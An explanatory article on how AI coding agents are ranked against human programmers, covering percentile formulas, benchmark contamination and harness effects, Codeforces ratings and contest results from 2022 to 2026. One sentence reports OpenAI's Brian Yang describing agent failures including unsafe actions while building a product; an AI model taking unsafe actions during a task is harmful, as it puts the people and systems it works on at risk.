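# Ranking AI Coding Agents Against Human Programmers

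## What does it mean to rank a coding agent among human programmers?

A coding agent is a language model together with the software that lets it read files, run code and work through a programming task in many steps. Developers use coding agents to write, test and repair programs. People who sell or discuss these agents often compare them with human programmers, saying that an agent is better than some percentage of programmers or works at the level of an engineer of a certain seniority.

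A percentile expresses the first of those statements exactly. It is the percentage of a stated group that scores below a given score on a stated test. Published claims about coding agents seldom include the group, the test and the conditions together, and what is missing varies from claim to claim.

Contest results tend to be the most complete. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an AI system outscored every human contestant on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions. The listed limits do not include computing power, and a ranking against gifted teenagers does not show how the system would rank among working developers.

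Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model "scored higher than any human candidate ever" on a two-hour test for applicants to one of the company's engineering teams. The announcement does not state how many applicants took the test, how good they were, or whether they had help from AI.

Some industry leaders rank agents by job title. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, predicted in January 2025 that his company would probably have an AI that year that could act as a "mid-level engineer" (Fortune, 2025). A few months later he forecast agents that write better code than "the average very good person on the team", as quoted in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code*. The investor Tunguz reported that the leader of the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, said "Codex is now a senior engineer". None of these remarks comes with a test,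 and testing Zuckerberg's second claim would first require deciding who counts as very good.

### Scores and baselines

Most numbers about coding agents come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. SWE-bench, one of the most quoted, contains 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source projects, 850 of them from the web framework Django (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). An agent's score is the percentage of problems it solves, which readers can easily mistake for the percentage of programmers it outperforms. An agent that solves 80% of a benchmark might rank above every programmer or below most of them. Finding out which requires a human baseline, meaning human results on the same tasks.

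The score also depends on the harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and prompts and sets its retries and limits on time and computing. For the results Willison describes, the benchmark's maintainers ran every model in the same small harness, about 9,000 lines of Python, so that it could not favour one model over another. Developers who report their own scores often choose their own set-up. The machines used to run the benchmark can also affect the score. Anthropic noted that after it reduced infrastructure failures in its hosting environment, two competitors' models scored higher on one benchmark than their developers had reported.

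Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. It can turn a test of skill into a test of recall, and public benchmarks are especially vulnerable to it. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes SWE-bench Verified as the most visible case of a wider problem with contamination and faulty answer keys. OpenAI released this version of SWE-bench in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Adding a human baseline does not fix contamination, because if the agent has seen the answers and the people have not, even a precise percentile is worthless for comparing their skill.

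### The formula

Let P be the reference population (the group of people among whom the agent is ranked), T the set of tasks and C the conditions under which everyone works. A scoring rule turns each person's or agent's work into a number. Then:

**percentile of score s = 100 × (share of P that scores below s on T under C)**

Suppose ten programmers attempt twenty tasks in two hours, with one submission per task and a point for each program that passes its tests. They score 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 16 and 18. The agent scores 14, higher than eight of the ten, which puts it at the 80th percentile of this group on this test. We can now change one thing at a time while keeping the same ten people and agent.

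| What changes | Agent's score | Programmers below it | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 8 | 80 |
| The agent makes several tries at each task and submits the best | 17 | 9 | 90 |
| Everyone gets a full day; the agent gains nothing, and the programmers who had 11, 12 and 13 pass it | 14 | 5 | 50 |
| A reviewer must also accept the code, and rejects five of the agent's programs and one of each person's | 9 | 4 | 40 |

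The figures are invented, but each change reflects a choice real evaluators make. A headline that gave only the percentile would leave out all of these choices.

P needs the most care, because "programmers" can mean students, hobbyists, job applicants, contest entrants or salaried professionals, and the same score ranks differently in each group. The claim also covers more people than were tested. Even if the ten programmers were a random draw from a large profession, a result of eight out of ten would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true percentile anywhere from about 44 to 97. Ten volunteers are not a random draw, and this range does not include the error that introduces.

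The choice of T can change the ranking. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports the company's tests of six models on two versions of its own benchmark. The newer version has larger tasks, more kinds of work and stricter grading. The model SWE-2 came third on the older version, with 50.0%, and last on the newer one, with 23.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 led on both and lost only about nine points. If there had been a human baseline, SWE-2's percentile would very likely have depended on the version used.

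An agent's rank depends partly on how solutions are scored. Automated tests check whether a program works. Cognition's graders also check whether a project's maintainers would accept the change, and they give zero to any solution that fails an essential criterion. Ties also affect the rank because the formula counts only people who score below the agent. If six of ten programmers complete a single pass-or-fail task, an agent that also completes it ranks at the 40th percentile, even though no one scored higher.

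The agent's own score also varies. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that a system's results can differ wildly when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps. If the agent in the example scored 12 on one run and 17 on the next, it would move from the 60th percentile to the 90th. A claim about the agent's rank should therefore use its average score over several runs and include how much the runs differed.

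### Why the conditions cover so much

A ranking depends on the conditions of the comparison, most obviously the time limit. People and agents use time differently, so the winner under a short limit can lose under a long one, as in the third row of the table.

The number of attempts also matters, though less obviously. A person with two hours usually produces one solution. Software can run many copies of a model at once and pick the most promising result within the same two hours, and Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that it had done this for its hiring-test score. This is fair if customers can buy the agent in the same form. But it makes a time limit a poor measure of equal effort, so a comparison must also report computing cost. Cognition publishes each model's average cost per attempt in dollars next to its score, so readers can see how much a few more points cost.

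Tools are harder to account for. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, including the harness, because that is what people will use and because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They concede that a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone builds it a better harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. To address this, they propose giving the human participants the same tools as the AI system.

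Applying that remedy to programmers in 2026 raises the question of whether the humans may use AI. If all ten programmers in the example could run the same agent and hand in its work unchanged, none of them would need to score below it, and its percentile would fall to zero. The test would then measure what people add to the agent. This question already arises in practice. According to Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, the best human result within two hours on Anthropic's hiring test came from someone who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model. An unaided baseline is right for comparing machine skill with human skill, but an aided one is more useful to an employer whose developers already work with agents. If a claim doesn't specify its baseline, readers can't tell which comparison it makes.

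### "Levels of AGI"

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses human percentiles in a general scale of AI ability. The scale is meant to measure progress toward "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly an AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It rates systems on performance and generality. For performance, an "Emerging" system equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that leading language models were Competent at a few tasks, including "simple coding", and Emerging at most others.

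The paper compares AI systems with adults who possess the relevant skill. In its example of English writing, these are people who are literate and fluent in English. The rule is much less clear for programming, because someone who finished an introductory course and an engineer with twenty years of practice both possess the skill in some sense. The median of the two groups combined is far from the median of either. The paper also doesn't apply the rule strictly. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, which compares it with people in general rather than with skilled illustrators.

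Morris and colleagues acknowledge the other gaps. They do not specify which tasks count, what proportion of them a system must master, or whether the humans may use tools, including AI tools. They suggest that tool use depends on the task, and that a self-driving car, for example, should be compared with a driver who has modern driver assistance, since that is the realistic alternative. Their levels provide vocabulary and thresholds, but the paper offers no benchmark, so someone else would have to design a way to measure a coding agent's level.

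Some of the scheme's authors have since changed parts of it. A September 2025 revision renames Virtuoso "Exceptional" and keeps the threshold. In January 2026, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, redefined the levels as a floor of general capability that particular skills may rise well above. They say the reference population can be either a representative sample of all adults or a sample of experts, and consider experts especially useful for practical skills such as coding.

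The paper's worked example estimates a percentile without counting how many people scored below the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on a mathematics contest for school students. The human mean was 6.24 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 3.5, so the model was (13.2 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the mean. The paper converts this to roughly the top 3% by assuming that human scores follow a bell curve. With this mean and standard deviation, that assumption puts a perfect score near the 99.4th percentile, whether one contestant in a thousand got full marks or one in twenty. When the individual human scores are available, it is better to count how many fall below the model's.

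The larger change came in March 2026 with a framework by Burnell and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the 2023 paper. The framework keeps the central calculation, the percentage of a human sample that a system outperforms. But the sample is now a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and the tests cover ten cognitive faculties such as memory, reasoning and attention. This sample is reasonable for measuring general intelligence but nearly useless for programming, since most such adults cannot program at all and an agent with very modest skill could outperform almost all of them. The framework also does not treat programming as a separate faculty. Understanding code falls under perception, producing it under generation, and knowledge of it under memory. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the framework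 and a public competition to build the tests, which did not yet exist.

### Speed, cost and employment

Even a well-specified percentile only compares an agent with programmers, but people often use it to draw other conclusions, such as how much the agent speeds up a developer. In support of the senior-engineer remark, Tunguz cited figures showing that 92% of OpenAI's technical staff used Codex daily and that these engineers completed 70% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per week. Both figures describe people working with the agent, not the agent's rank among them. A mediocre agent may save an expert hours of routine work, and an agent that beats most programmers can slow its user down if checking its output takes longer than writing the code. Company figures like these are also open to dispute, as The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s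 code* noted alongside the claim in its title.

Cost is also separate from rank. When Zuckerberg predicted a mid-level AI engineer, he added that it would at first be "really expensive to run". By August 2026, the software engineer Goedecke (2026), in *You have to beat the models at something*, put the price of writing code at about $100 a month and the price of an engineer at 100 to 1,000 times as much. At that ratio, an agent well below the median programmer may be worth buying, and its rank has little to do with the decision.

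Whether an agent could hold a programmer's job depends on all the work the job involves. InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (2026) covers a talk in which Brian Yang of OpenAI described building ChatGPT's advertising product with no human-written code. Yang framed the engineers as managers of agents, and he described layers of testing and batched code reviews as well as failures such as sloppy code and unsafe actions. Goedecke thinks models have improved little at two parts of the work, deep familiarity with a particular codebase and technical communication. His list may not last, since he had counted making working changes to large codebases among the things models could not do at the start of 2026 and had dropped it by August. Anthropic acknowledged that its hiring test leaves out collaboration, communication and the instincts that engineers develop over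 years. Test designers could add some of these to T, but the test would take longer and scorers would agree less. Burnell and colleagues, whose framework ranks systems by percentile, still consider it "absolutely critical" to test a system on the workflows where an organisation means to use it.

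## How do programming contests produce a percentile, and what have they shown?

The organisers of a programming contest set most of the terms in the percentile formula in advance by choosing the tasks, time limit and scoring rule. Contestants then attempt the same problems under the same rules. For a typical problem, they write a short program that must give the right answer to every valid input within limits on running time and memory, and the organisers use automated tests to judge it.

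A contest ranks only its own entrants. To compare people who entered different contests, organisers use their placings to compute a contest rating for each person. Two people's ratings can then be used to estimate the chance that one will finish above the other. Most of the ratings AI developers quote come from Codeforces, a website that hosts frequent contests for programmers worldwide.

### From contest places to a rating

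Codeforces adapted its ratings from the Elo system, which chess players know. The site's creator, who posts as MikeMirzayanov (2015), published the calculation in *Open Codeforces Rating System*. It starts with a prediction about two people. If A has rating Ra and B has rating Rb, then:

**chance that A finishes above B = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))**

Two people with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of beating the other. The higher-rated person has about a 76% chance with a 200-point lead and about a 91% chance with a 400-point lead.

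The next step is to calculate each entrant's expected rank in the whole field, which is 1 plus the sum of every other entrant's chance of finishing ahead. Before one Codeforces round, for example, the contestant tourist had a rating of 3503 and an expected rank of about 1.7, while Petr had a rating of 3029 and an expected rank of about 10.7.

After the contest, we can run the calculation backwards to find the rating R at which the entrant's expected rank would have equalled the actual rank. R is the entrant's performance rating for that contest. Expected rank always improves as R rises, so a computer can find R by trying values and narrowing the range.

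Suppose an agent finishes second against three people rated 1500, 1900 and 2300. The table shows what several trial values of R would predict.

| Trial R | Chance the 1500 finishes ahead | Chance the 1900 finishes ahead | Chance the 2300 finishes ahead | Expected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 2.26 |
| 2110 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 2.01 |
| 2200 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 1.81 |
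| 3000 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

Second place therefore corresponds to a performance rating of about 2110. A first-place finish would require all three chances to be exactly zero. They shrink as R rises but never reach zero, so no finite rating corresponds to first place.

Codeforces moves an entrant's old rating only part of the way towards this number. It takes the geometric mean of the entrant's expected and actual ranks, finds the rating that would give that expected rank, and moves the old rating halfway towards it. If the agent in the example had entered with a rating of 1900, its expected rank would have been 2.5. The geometric mean of 2.5 and its actual rank of 2 is 2.24, which corresponds to a rating of about 2011. The agent's new rating would therefore be about 1956, before a small correction to prevent inflation. An account's rating thus reflects a history of contests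 and changes slowly after one good result. AI developers usually publish performance ratings, which don't take an earlier rating into account.

### Rating a model that never entered

Codeforces restricts AI use in live rounds, so researchers usually give a model the problems after a contest ends, score its programs, and work out where that score would have placed it in the official standings.

Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, turned this into a standard procedure. They used 387 problems from 54 contests held from May to November 2024 and allowed each model up to eight submissions per problem. A bot submitted the programs to Codeforces, where the site's hidden tests judged them. For each contest, the researchers computed the model's score, including the site's penalties for failed attempts, inserted the model into the human ranking and solved for R. The final rating is the average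 of these ratings across the contests.

Averaging is necessary because a rating from a single contest is very noisy. For most models, ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points across contests, since solving one more problem could lift a weak model past a large share of the contestants. Averaging over 54 contests reduced the uncertainty to about 50 points.

The equation printed in the paper omits the 1 from the expected rank. (MikeMirzayanov's first English version had the same error, which he corrected within a week.) The omission has little effect on a model in the middle of a field of thousands, but near the top it lowers the rating, and it gives first place a finite value. In the example above, the winner would get about 2110, the rating that the correct equation gives second place.

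Quan and colleagues also derived percentiles from the public ratings of Codeforces users in November 2024. The median rating was 1073, the 90th percentile 1603, the 99th percentile 2157 and the highest 4009. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o1-mini, was rated 1578, or roughly the 89th percentile. The gap between the 99th percentile and the highest rating is wider than the gap between the 1st and 99th percentiles. Percentiles therefore barely distinguish contestants rated above about 2150, so comparing their strength requires their ratings.

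The choice of contests greatly affects a model's rating, even when the procedure is fixed. In rounds that combined the two hardest divisions, o1-mini was rated 1197, compared with 1906 in Division 3, which is for people rated up to 1600. Using the same conversion from rating to percentile, those ratings put it at about the 58th and 96th percentiles.

### What moves the figure

A system can gain hundreds of rating points by writing many programs before it submits any. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI simulated Codeforces rounds with o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training on programming. The model's rating was 1807. With the same model, the rating rose to 2092 when OpenAI discarded programs that failed the public example tests, and to 2214 when it used a fuller procedure that grouped programs by their outputs on generated inputs and then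 ranked them.

OpenAI also entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Like the human contestants, it had ten hours to solve six problems and could make up to 50 submissions per problem. It wrote thousands of candidate programs for each problem and chose 50 to submit. These scored 213 points out of 600, which put it at the 49th percentile. Choosing the 50 at random would have scored 156 points on average. Raising only the submission limit, to 10,000 per problem, increased the score to 362.14, just above the threshold for a gold medal, which about a twelfth of contestants win.

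For its later model o3, OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem and used a learned scoring function to pick them from 1,162 samples. On one problem rated 2300, only six samples were correct. Ten samples picked at random would have had about a 5% chance of including a correct one, but the scoring function ranked a correct one first. The rating therefore reflects the model, the selection method and the computing power together.

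The harness has a similar effect. *Solvita* (2026) tested an agent that works through problems in repeated steps. Three models that rated between 2700 and 2850 on their own all passed 3000 inside its harness. The test used 12 Codeforces rounds, numbered 952 to 963, which the paper describes as later than the models' training data. But those rounds took place in mid-2024 and the paper is from May 2026, so the models may have seen the problems in training, and the absolute ratings may be too high. The gain from the harness is more credible because the same models attempted the same problems with and without it, although that gain could also shrink on unseen problems.

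#### Speed and easy problems

Codeforces rates problems as well as people. A problem is rated 2700 if a contestant rated 2700 has a 50% chance of solving it. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a rating of 2727 for o3, which, taken at face value, would suggest that the model could solve such problems about half the time.

Codeforces user raoxj (2024) explained in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* how a model can match a strong human's total score without solving any problem as hard as the human did. A problem is worth fewer points as the contest goes on. People who solve a problem near the limit of their ability usually do so late and collect less than 60% of its points, while a model that solves easier problems in the first minute collects nearly all of the points for those problems.

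The post tested this on eight recent rounds, assuming that a model solves problems in order, instantly and at the first attempt. In Codeforces Round 990 (Division 1), a performance rating of about 2727 required 2,492 points. A model could reach that by solving the first two problems and having an 83% chance of solving the third, which was rated only 2100. Across the Division 1 rounds, a model needed to be certain of solving problems rated 1600 to 1700 and to have a good chance of solving those rated 2100 to 2400. Assuming one failed submission per problem raised the required success rates but did not change which problems the model had to solve.

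raoxj had to guess at OpenAI's method, which the company described two months later in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. OpenAI had anticipated the objection. For each problem that o3 solved, it awarded the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. The rating, 2724 in this version, therefore gave o3 no bonus for superhuman speed, and OpenAI expected that using the model's real speed on a large cluster would have raised it.

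OpenAI's problem-by-problem results show that o3 did solve problems at the level its rating suggested, at least with ten submissions chosen from more than a thousand samples. In the test contests, it solved eight of the 11 problems rated from 2700 to 2900 and three of the 24 rated 3000 or higher. The post's arithmetic is still right, and it applies fully to ratings computed as in *CodeElo*, where models submit within the first minute and receive no time penalty.

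#### Tools

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 584 contest problems without external tools such as a terminal or web search. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, was rated 2116, which put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants. With tools, o3 and o4-mini-high had reportedly exceeded 2700. By the Codeforces formula, a contestant rated 2116 has about a 3% chance of finishing above one rated 2700. Tools may not account for the whole gap, because the main results in *LiveCodeBench Pro* are for one attempt per problem, whereas OpenAI had given o3 ten.

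The test also showed that a single rating can hide large differences in performance. The model solved 83.1% of the problems rated up to 2000, 53.5% of those rated from 2000 to 3000, and none of those rated above 3000. It exceeded grandmaster level, one of the site's top ranks, on only three kinds of problem. On interactive problems, where a program must exchange messages with the judge, its rating fell to about 1500. Zheng and colleagues found that people's ratings varied less from one kind of problem to another. A human rating of 2100 is therefore a reasonable guide to performance on an unfamiliar kind of problem, unlike the model's rating.

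Their conclusion that expert humans still excelled on the hard problems was fair in June 2025 but did not last. By March 2026, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as solving 5.9% of the hard problems from the first quarter of 2025 and 23.1% of those from the second quarter. The live results described below show much stronger performance.

#### Weak tests and familiar problems

A program that passes its tests may still be wrong or too slow. Contest sites often hide their test data, so benchmark designers who copy the problems have to write their own tests. According to figures cited by Quan and colleagues, about 4% of programs that pass all the tests in CodeContests, a widely used collection, give wrong answers on the real tests, and about 42% run out of time. An evaluator using such tests would accept many solutions from a model that a contest would reject from a human. Roughly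 30% of Codeforces problems also accept more than one correct output, and judging them requires a special program that the site does not release. Submitting to Codeforces itself avoids both difficulties, but it depends on the site's cooperation and adds to the load on its servers.

Contamination is a particular danger here because contestants publish and discuss solutions within hours. OpenAI used contests held after o3's training data ended and searched that data for the test problems. Zheng and colleagues collected problems while contests were still running, before any solutions had appeared. This prevents contamination if a model is tested immediately, but a model built a year later may have been trained on the solutions. A live contest with new problems gives the strongest protection, if the system has no internet access.

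#### From rating to percentile

The last choice is how to convert the rating into a percentile. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI placed GPT-4o's rating of 808 at the 11th percentile. In the *CodeElo* table by Quan and colleagues, the same rating falls at about the 31st. The two scales are closer at higher ratings, with o1's rating of 1673 at the 89th percentile on OpenAI's scale and just under the 93rd on *CodeElo*'s. OpenAI refers to the Codeforces leaderboard of active participants, while *CodeElo* covers public user ratings in general. Lapsed accounts with low ratings may explain the difference, though neither paper tests this. Whatever the cause, "the percentage of Codeforces users" can refer to different populations, which is a separate issue from who enters contests in the first place.

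### Codeforces figures from 2022 to 2026

Even allowing for those choices, the published figures show very fast progress. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode, published in 2022, and its successor AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million candidate programs per problem and submitted ten. AlphaCode 2 solved nearly twice as many problems as AlphaCode and reached the 85th percentile. Both were specialised systems. GPT-4, a general model released in March 2023, had a Codeforces rating of 392 by OpenAI's own estimate, close to the bottom of the scale.

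The next large rise came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview had a rating of 1258, o1 had 1673, and o3 reached 2727 at the end of 2024. OpenAI said this put o3 among the top 200 active participants worldwide, but acknowledged that the best people still solved more problems.

In *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, published in February 2026, Google announced a rating of 3455 for a reasoning mode of its Gemini model. Taken at face value, that rating means the model would finish above an entrant with o3's rating of 2727 about 98% of the time, but the two ratings come from different procedures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the company used 222 problems from contests held between April and October 2025, made one attempt at each, and left out problems rated 1500 or below. One attempt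 is a stricter condition than o3's ten. Without the easy problems, however, the test was not a replay of whole contests against the human standings, and the document gives no formula for turning solved problems into a rating.

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported that the same evaluation rated Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 2512 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 2352. Both ratings are below the one OpenAI had published for o3 more than a year earlier. They are probably lower because the models had a single attempt without a large selection procedure and because the evaluators differed, not because the models were weaker programmers than o3. Ratings from different evaluators should therefore not be compared directly. Within Google's comparison, Deep Think's lead of more than 900 points over Gemini 3 Pro Preview is better evidence of progress than its rating of 3455.

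A month later, an AI system called GrandCode achieved the first results above the whole human field on Codeforces. It entered three live rounds on 21, 28 and 29 March 2026 and finished first in each, ahead of contestants with the site's highest title, legendary grandmaster. It was also the first to finish all the problems each time. Live entry removes several doubts that apply to simulated entry, because the problems were new, the site judged the programs, and the system's real speed counted. For the reason given earlier, none of the three wins has a finite performance rating on its own.

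### Against olympiad contestants

Anyone can enter Codeforces contests, but teachers and national committees have often already selected the students who compete in informatics olympiads. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared models with olympiad contestants on 403 problems from 72 contests, held by 14 olympiads between 2023 and 2025. The organisers of these contests release their full test data, an average of 60 tests per problem in this collection, so the researchers could avoid weak tests and did not have to depend on a website.

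OpenAI's GPT-5 did best. On average it outscored 81.76% of the human contestants, and it would have won a gold medal in half of the contests. Each model wrote eight programs per problem and kept the one with the highest score. This is more generous than a single attempt, but many olympiads also let contestants submit repeatedly and keep their best score. The contests were already public, so the models may have seen the problems in training. Zou and colleagues found very little link between scores and the age or familiarity of the problems.

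They also estimated Codeforces ratings by matching olympiad contestants to their accounts on the site. GPT-5's estimated rating was 2414, which is well above the 99th percentile of Codeforces users by the cutoffs in *CodeElo*. The same programs on the same problems put GPT-5 at about the 82nd percentile of olympiad contestants, and the difference is due to the reference population.

Medal counts can also mislead. The open model GPT-OSS-120B, at its highest reasoning setting, matched GPT-5 by winning gold in 50% of contests, but its average percentile was 72.88, nine points below GPT-5's. It must have done considerably worse in the contests where it missed gold.

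### Live finals in 2025 and 2026

The World Tour Finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, bring together 12 of the world's strongest competitive programmers in each of two divisions, algorithm and heuristic. Algorithm problems have exact answers, while heuristic problems are open-ended and entrants compete to find the best solution they can, such as the most efficient schedule or layout. OpenAI entered a system in the heuristic division in July 2025. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that after ten hours the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak had scored about 9.5% more than the AI. He was the only finalist to beat it. *AI loses in coding duel* (heise online, 2025) notes that he is a former OpenAI employee.

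Two months later, AI systems attempted the problems of the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. A problem counts only if the program passes every hidden test. Ties are broken by time taken, with 20 minutes added for each earlier wrong submission on a solved problem. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, which would have put it first. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last after nine submissions (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think performed at gold-medal level and solved a problem that no team had solved, which Breuer (2025) describes as a complex optimisation task. Any percentile from this contest compares the systems with teams, so it does not directly show how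 they would rank among individual students, who would presumably solve fewer problems alone.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, then reported that its agent had won an ordinary heuristic contest, AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, against 804 people, at a computing cost of $1,300. The field was much larger than at the World Tour Finals but also more mixed in skill.

The 2026 World Tour Finals were a harder test, and OpenAI's system won both divisions. Contestants in the heuristic division worked on a single problem over two days. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) required at least five minutes between submissions and barred submissions overnight. The final ranking used new test inputs, so an entrant could not win by tuning a program to the inputs behind the provisional scores. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world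 coding competition* (2026), the organisers had chosen a problem they expected to favour humans. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score, though he stressed how uncertain this was.

In the algorithm division, AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) set five problems worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. It broke ties by time, adding five minutes for each wrong attempt. OpenAI's system solved all five problems within the seven hours and scored the maximum of 8,300. The best human scored 4,300. None of the 12 finalists solved the third or fifth problem.

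The Decoder reports that the system had no internet access and consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that let it use more computing power. After two hours, it had failed several times on the fourth and fifth problems, and it took about three hours to solve the fourth. OpenAI sponsored the event, but it was AtCoder's contest, and human finalists attempted the same problems that day.

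OpenAI's systems rose from the 49th percentile at the 2024 IOI to sixth place among 330 contestants in 2025. The latest result is from August 2026, when a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA scored 535.4 out of 600 points. The best human scored 498.27, and the gold threshold was 361.12, as Ginsburg reports. The developers ran the system during the contest, before the problems became public. But the IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the official ranking, so the evidence that the system followed the rules comes from the developers.

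Ginsburg also reports that producing the score took up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors at once. For each problem, the developers planned to generate 1,800 programs over five rounds and submit the 50 most promising, using the scores from each round to guide the next. To make this possible, they compressed the model. The compressed version did worse on a single attempt, earning 52.8% of the points on the previous year's problems instead of 59.4%, but it produced text 3.7 times as fast. The developers judged that many attempts by a weaker model would beat fewer attempts by a stronger one. No contestant could make that trade, and the paper acknowledges that the two sides did not have equal resources.

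### When first place stops being informative

As of December 2026, there is strong evidence that the best AI systems outscore the best human contestants on new contest problems, under contest limits on time and submissions and with ample computing power. This evidence does not depend on one company, one contest or a simulated rating, and contamination cannot easily explain results on problems that nobody outside the organising committees had seen. It covers only precisely specified problems with automatic scoring, which are a small part of what professional developers do.

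The formula for a percentile gives the following for the main results, taking each AI system's place among the people or teams who competed.

| Contest | AI system's place | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 (OpenAI) | middle of the field | 49 |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2025 (OpenAI) | above 11 of 12 people | 92 |
| IOI 2025 (OpenAI) | above 325 of 330 people | 98 |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 (OpenAI) | above every team | 100 |
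| AtCoder heuristic final 2026 (OpenAI) | above all 12 people | 100 |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026 (OpenAI) | above all 12 people | 100 |
| IOI 2026 (NVIDIA) | above every contestant | 100 |

The last four rows all show the 100th percentile, although the results differed. The AI scored nearly twice as many points as the best human in the AtCoder algorithm final, while the winning margin at the IOI was about 7%. A system that improved tenfold after either contest would still be at the 100th percentile, and any two systems that beat everyone would tie. The performance rating cannot separate them either, because it has no finite value for first place. Beating every entrant also does not establish that nobody elsewhere could have done better. How much this matters depends on how many people took part and how the organisers chose them.

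Other measures remain useful after the percentile reaches its ceiling. Organisers can compare points, time to solve each problem or computing costs, and they can rank AI systems against one another. They can also give the humans extra time until they catch up. Dębiak's estimate of how many more days people would have needed is a rough version of this approach.

Repeated runs also show how much a system's results vary. After IOI 2026, the NVIDIA team ran a more general version of its system five times on the same problems. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, with an average of 521.72. The lowest-scoring run would have finished second, behind the best human. In a field of 330, finishing second instead of first would have lowered the percentile by about a third of a point and given the system a finite performance rating, which a first-place finish does not.

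## Can the skill of software developers be put on one scale?

A claim that an agent beats 80% of developers assumes that developers can be ranked on a single scale. If their ranking changed with every task, the percentile would apply only to the task on which it was measured. Researchers have studied this since the 1960s, mostly by giving several programmers the same task and comparing their times.

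### How much programmers differ

The best-known figure for how much programmers differ is 28 to 1. It comes from a 1968 paper by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, which tested whether programmers debug faster at a terminal (online) or when they hand in a program and wait two hours for the result (offline). Twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote and debugged two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to find the path through a maze. Half debugged the algebra program online and the maze program offline, and the other half did the reverse. The programmers were faster online, but the researchers thought the differences between individuals might matter more in practice. The 28 to 1 ratio comes from the algebra program, which took the slowest programmer 170 hours to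 debug and the fastest 6.

Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, re-examined the raw data and found that the ratio compared people who had worked under different conditions. Within a single condition, the largest gap was 14 to 1. Three of the twelve programmers had written in assembly language, which requires writing out the machine's individual instructions, and two of those three took the longest. Without them, the gap fell to 9.5 to 1. Prechelt's more basic objection was that a ratio of worst to best keeps growing as more people take part, since somebody will always take a little longer.

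To get a steadier figure, Prechelt collected working times from 61 experiments, or parts of experiments, most of them with computer science students. The slowest quarter of a group typically took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter, and the slower half took about twice as long as the faster half. Professionals may not differ much more than students. In a 1984 field study that Prechelt cites, 166 developers from 35 organisations did the same task, and the slower half took 1.9 times as long as the faster half.

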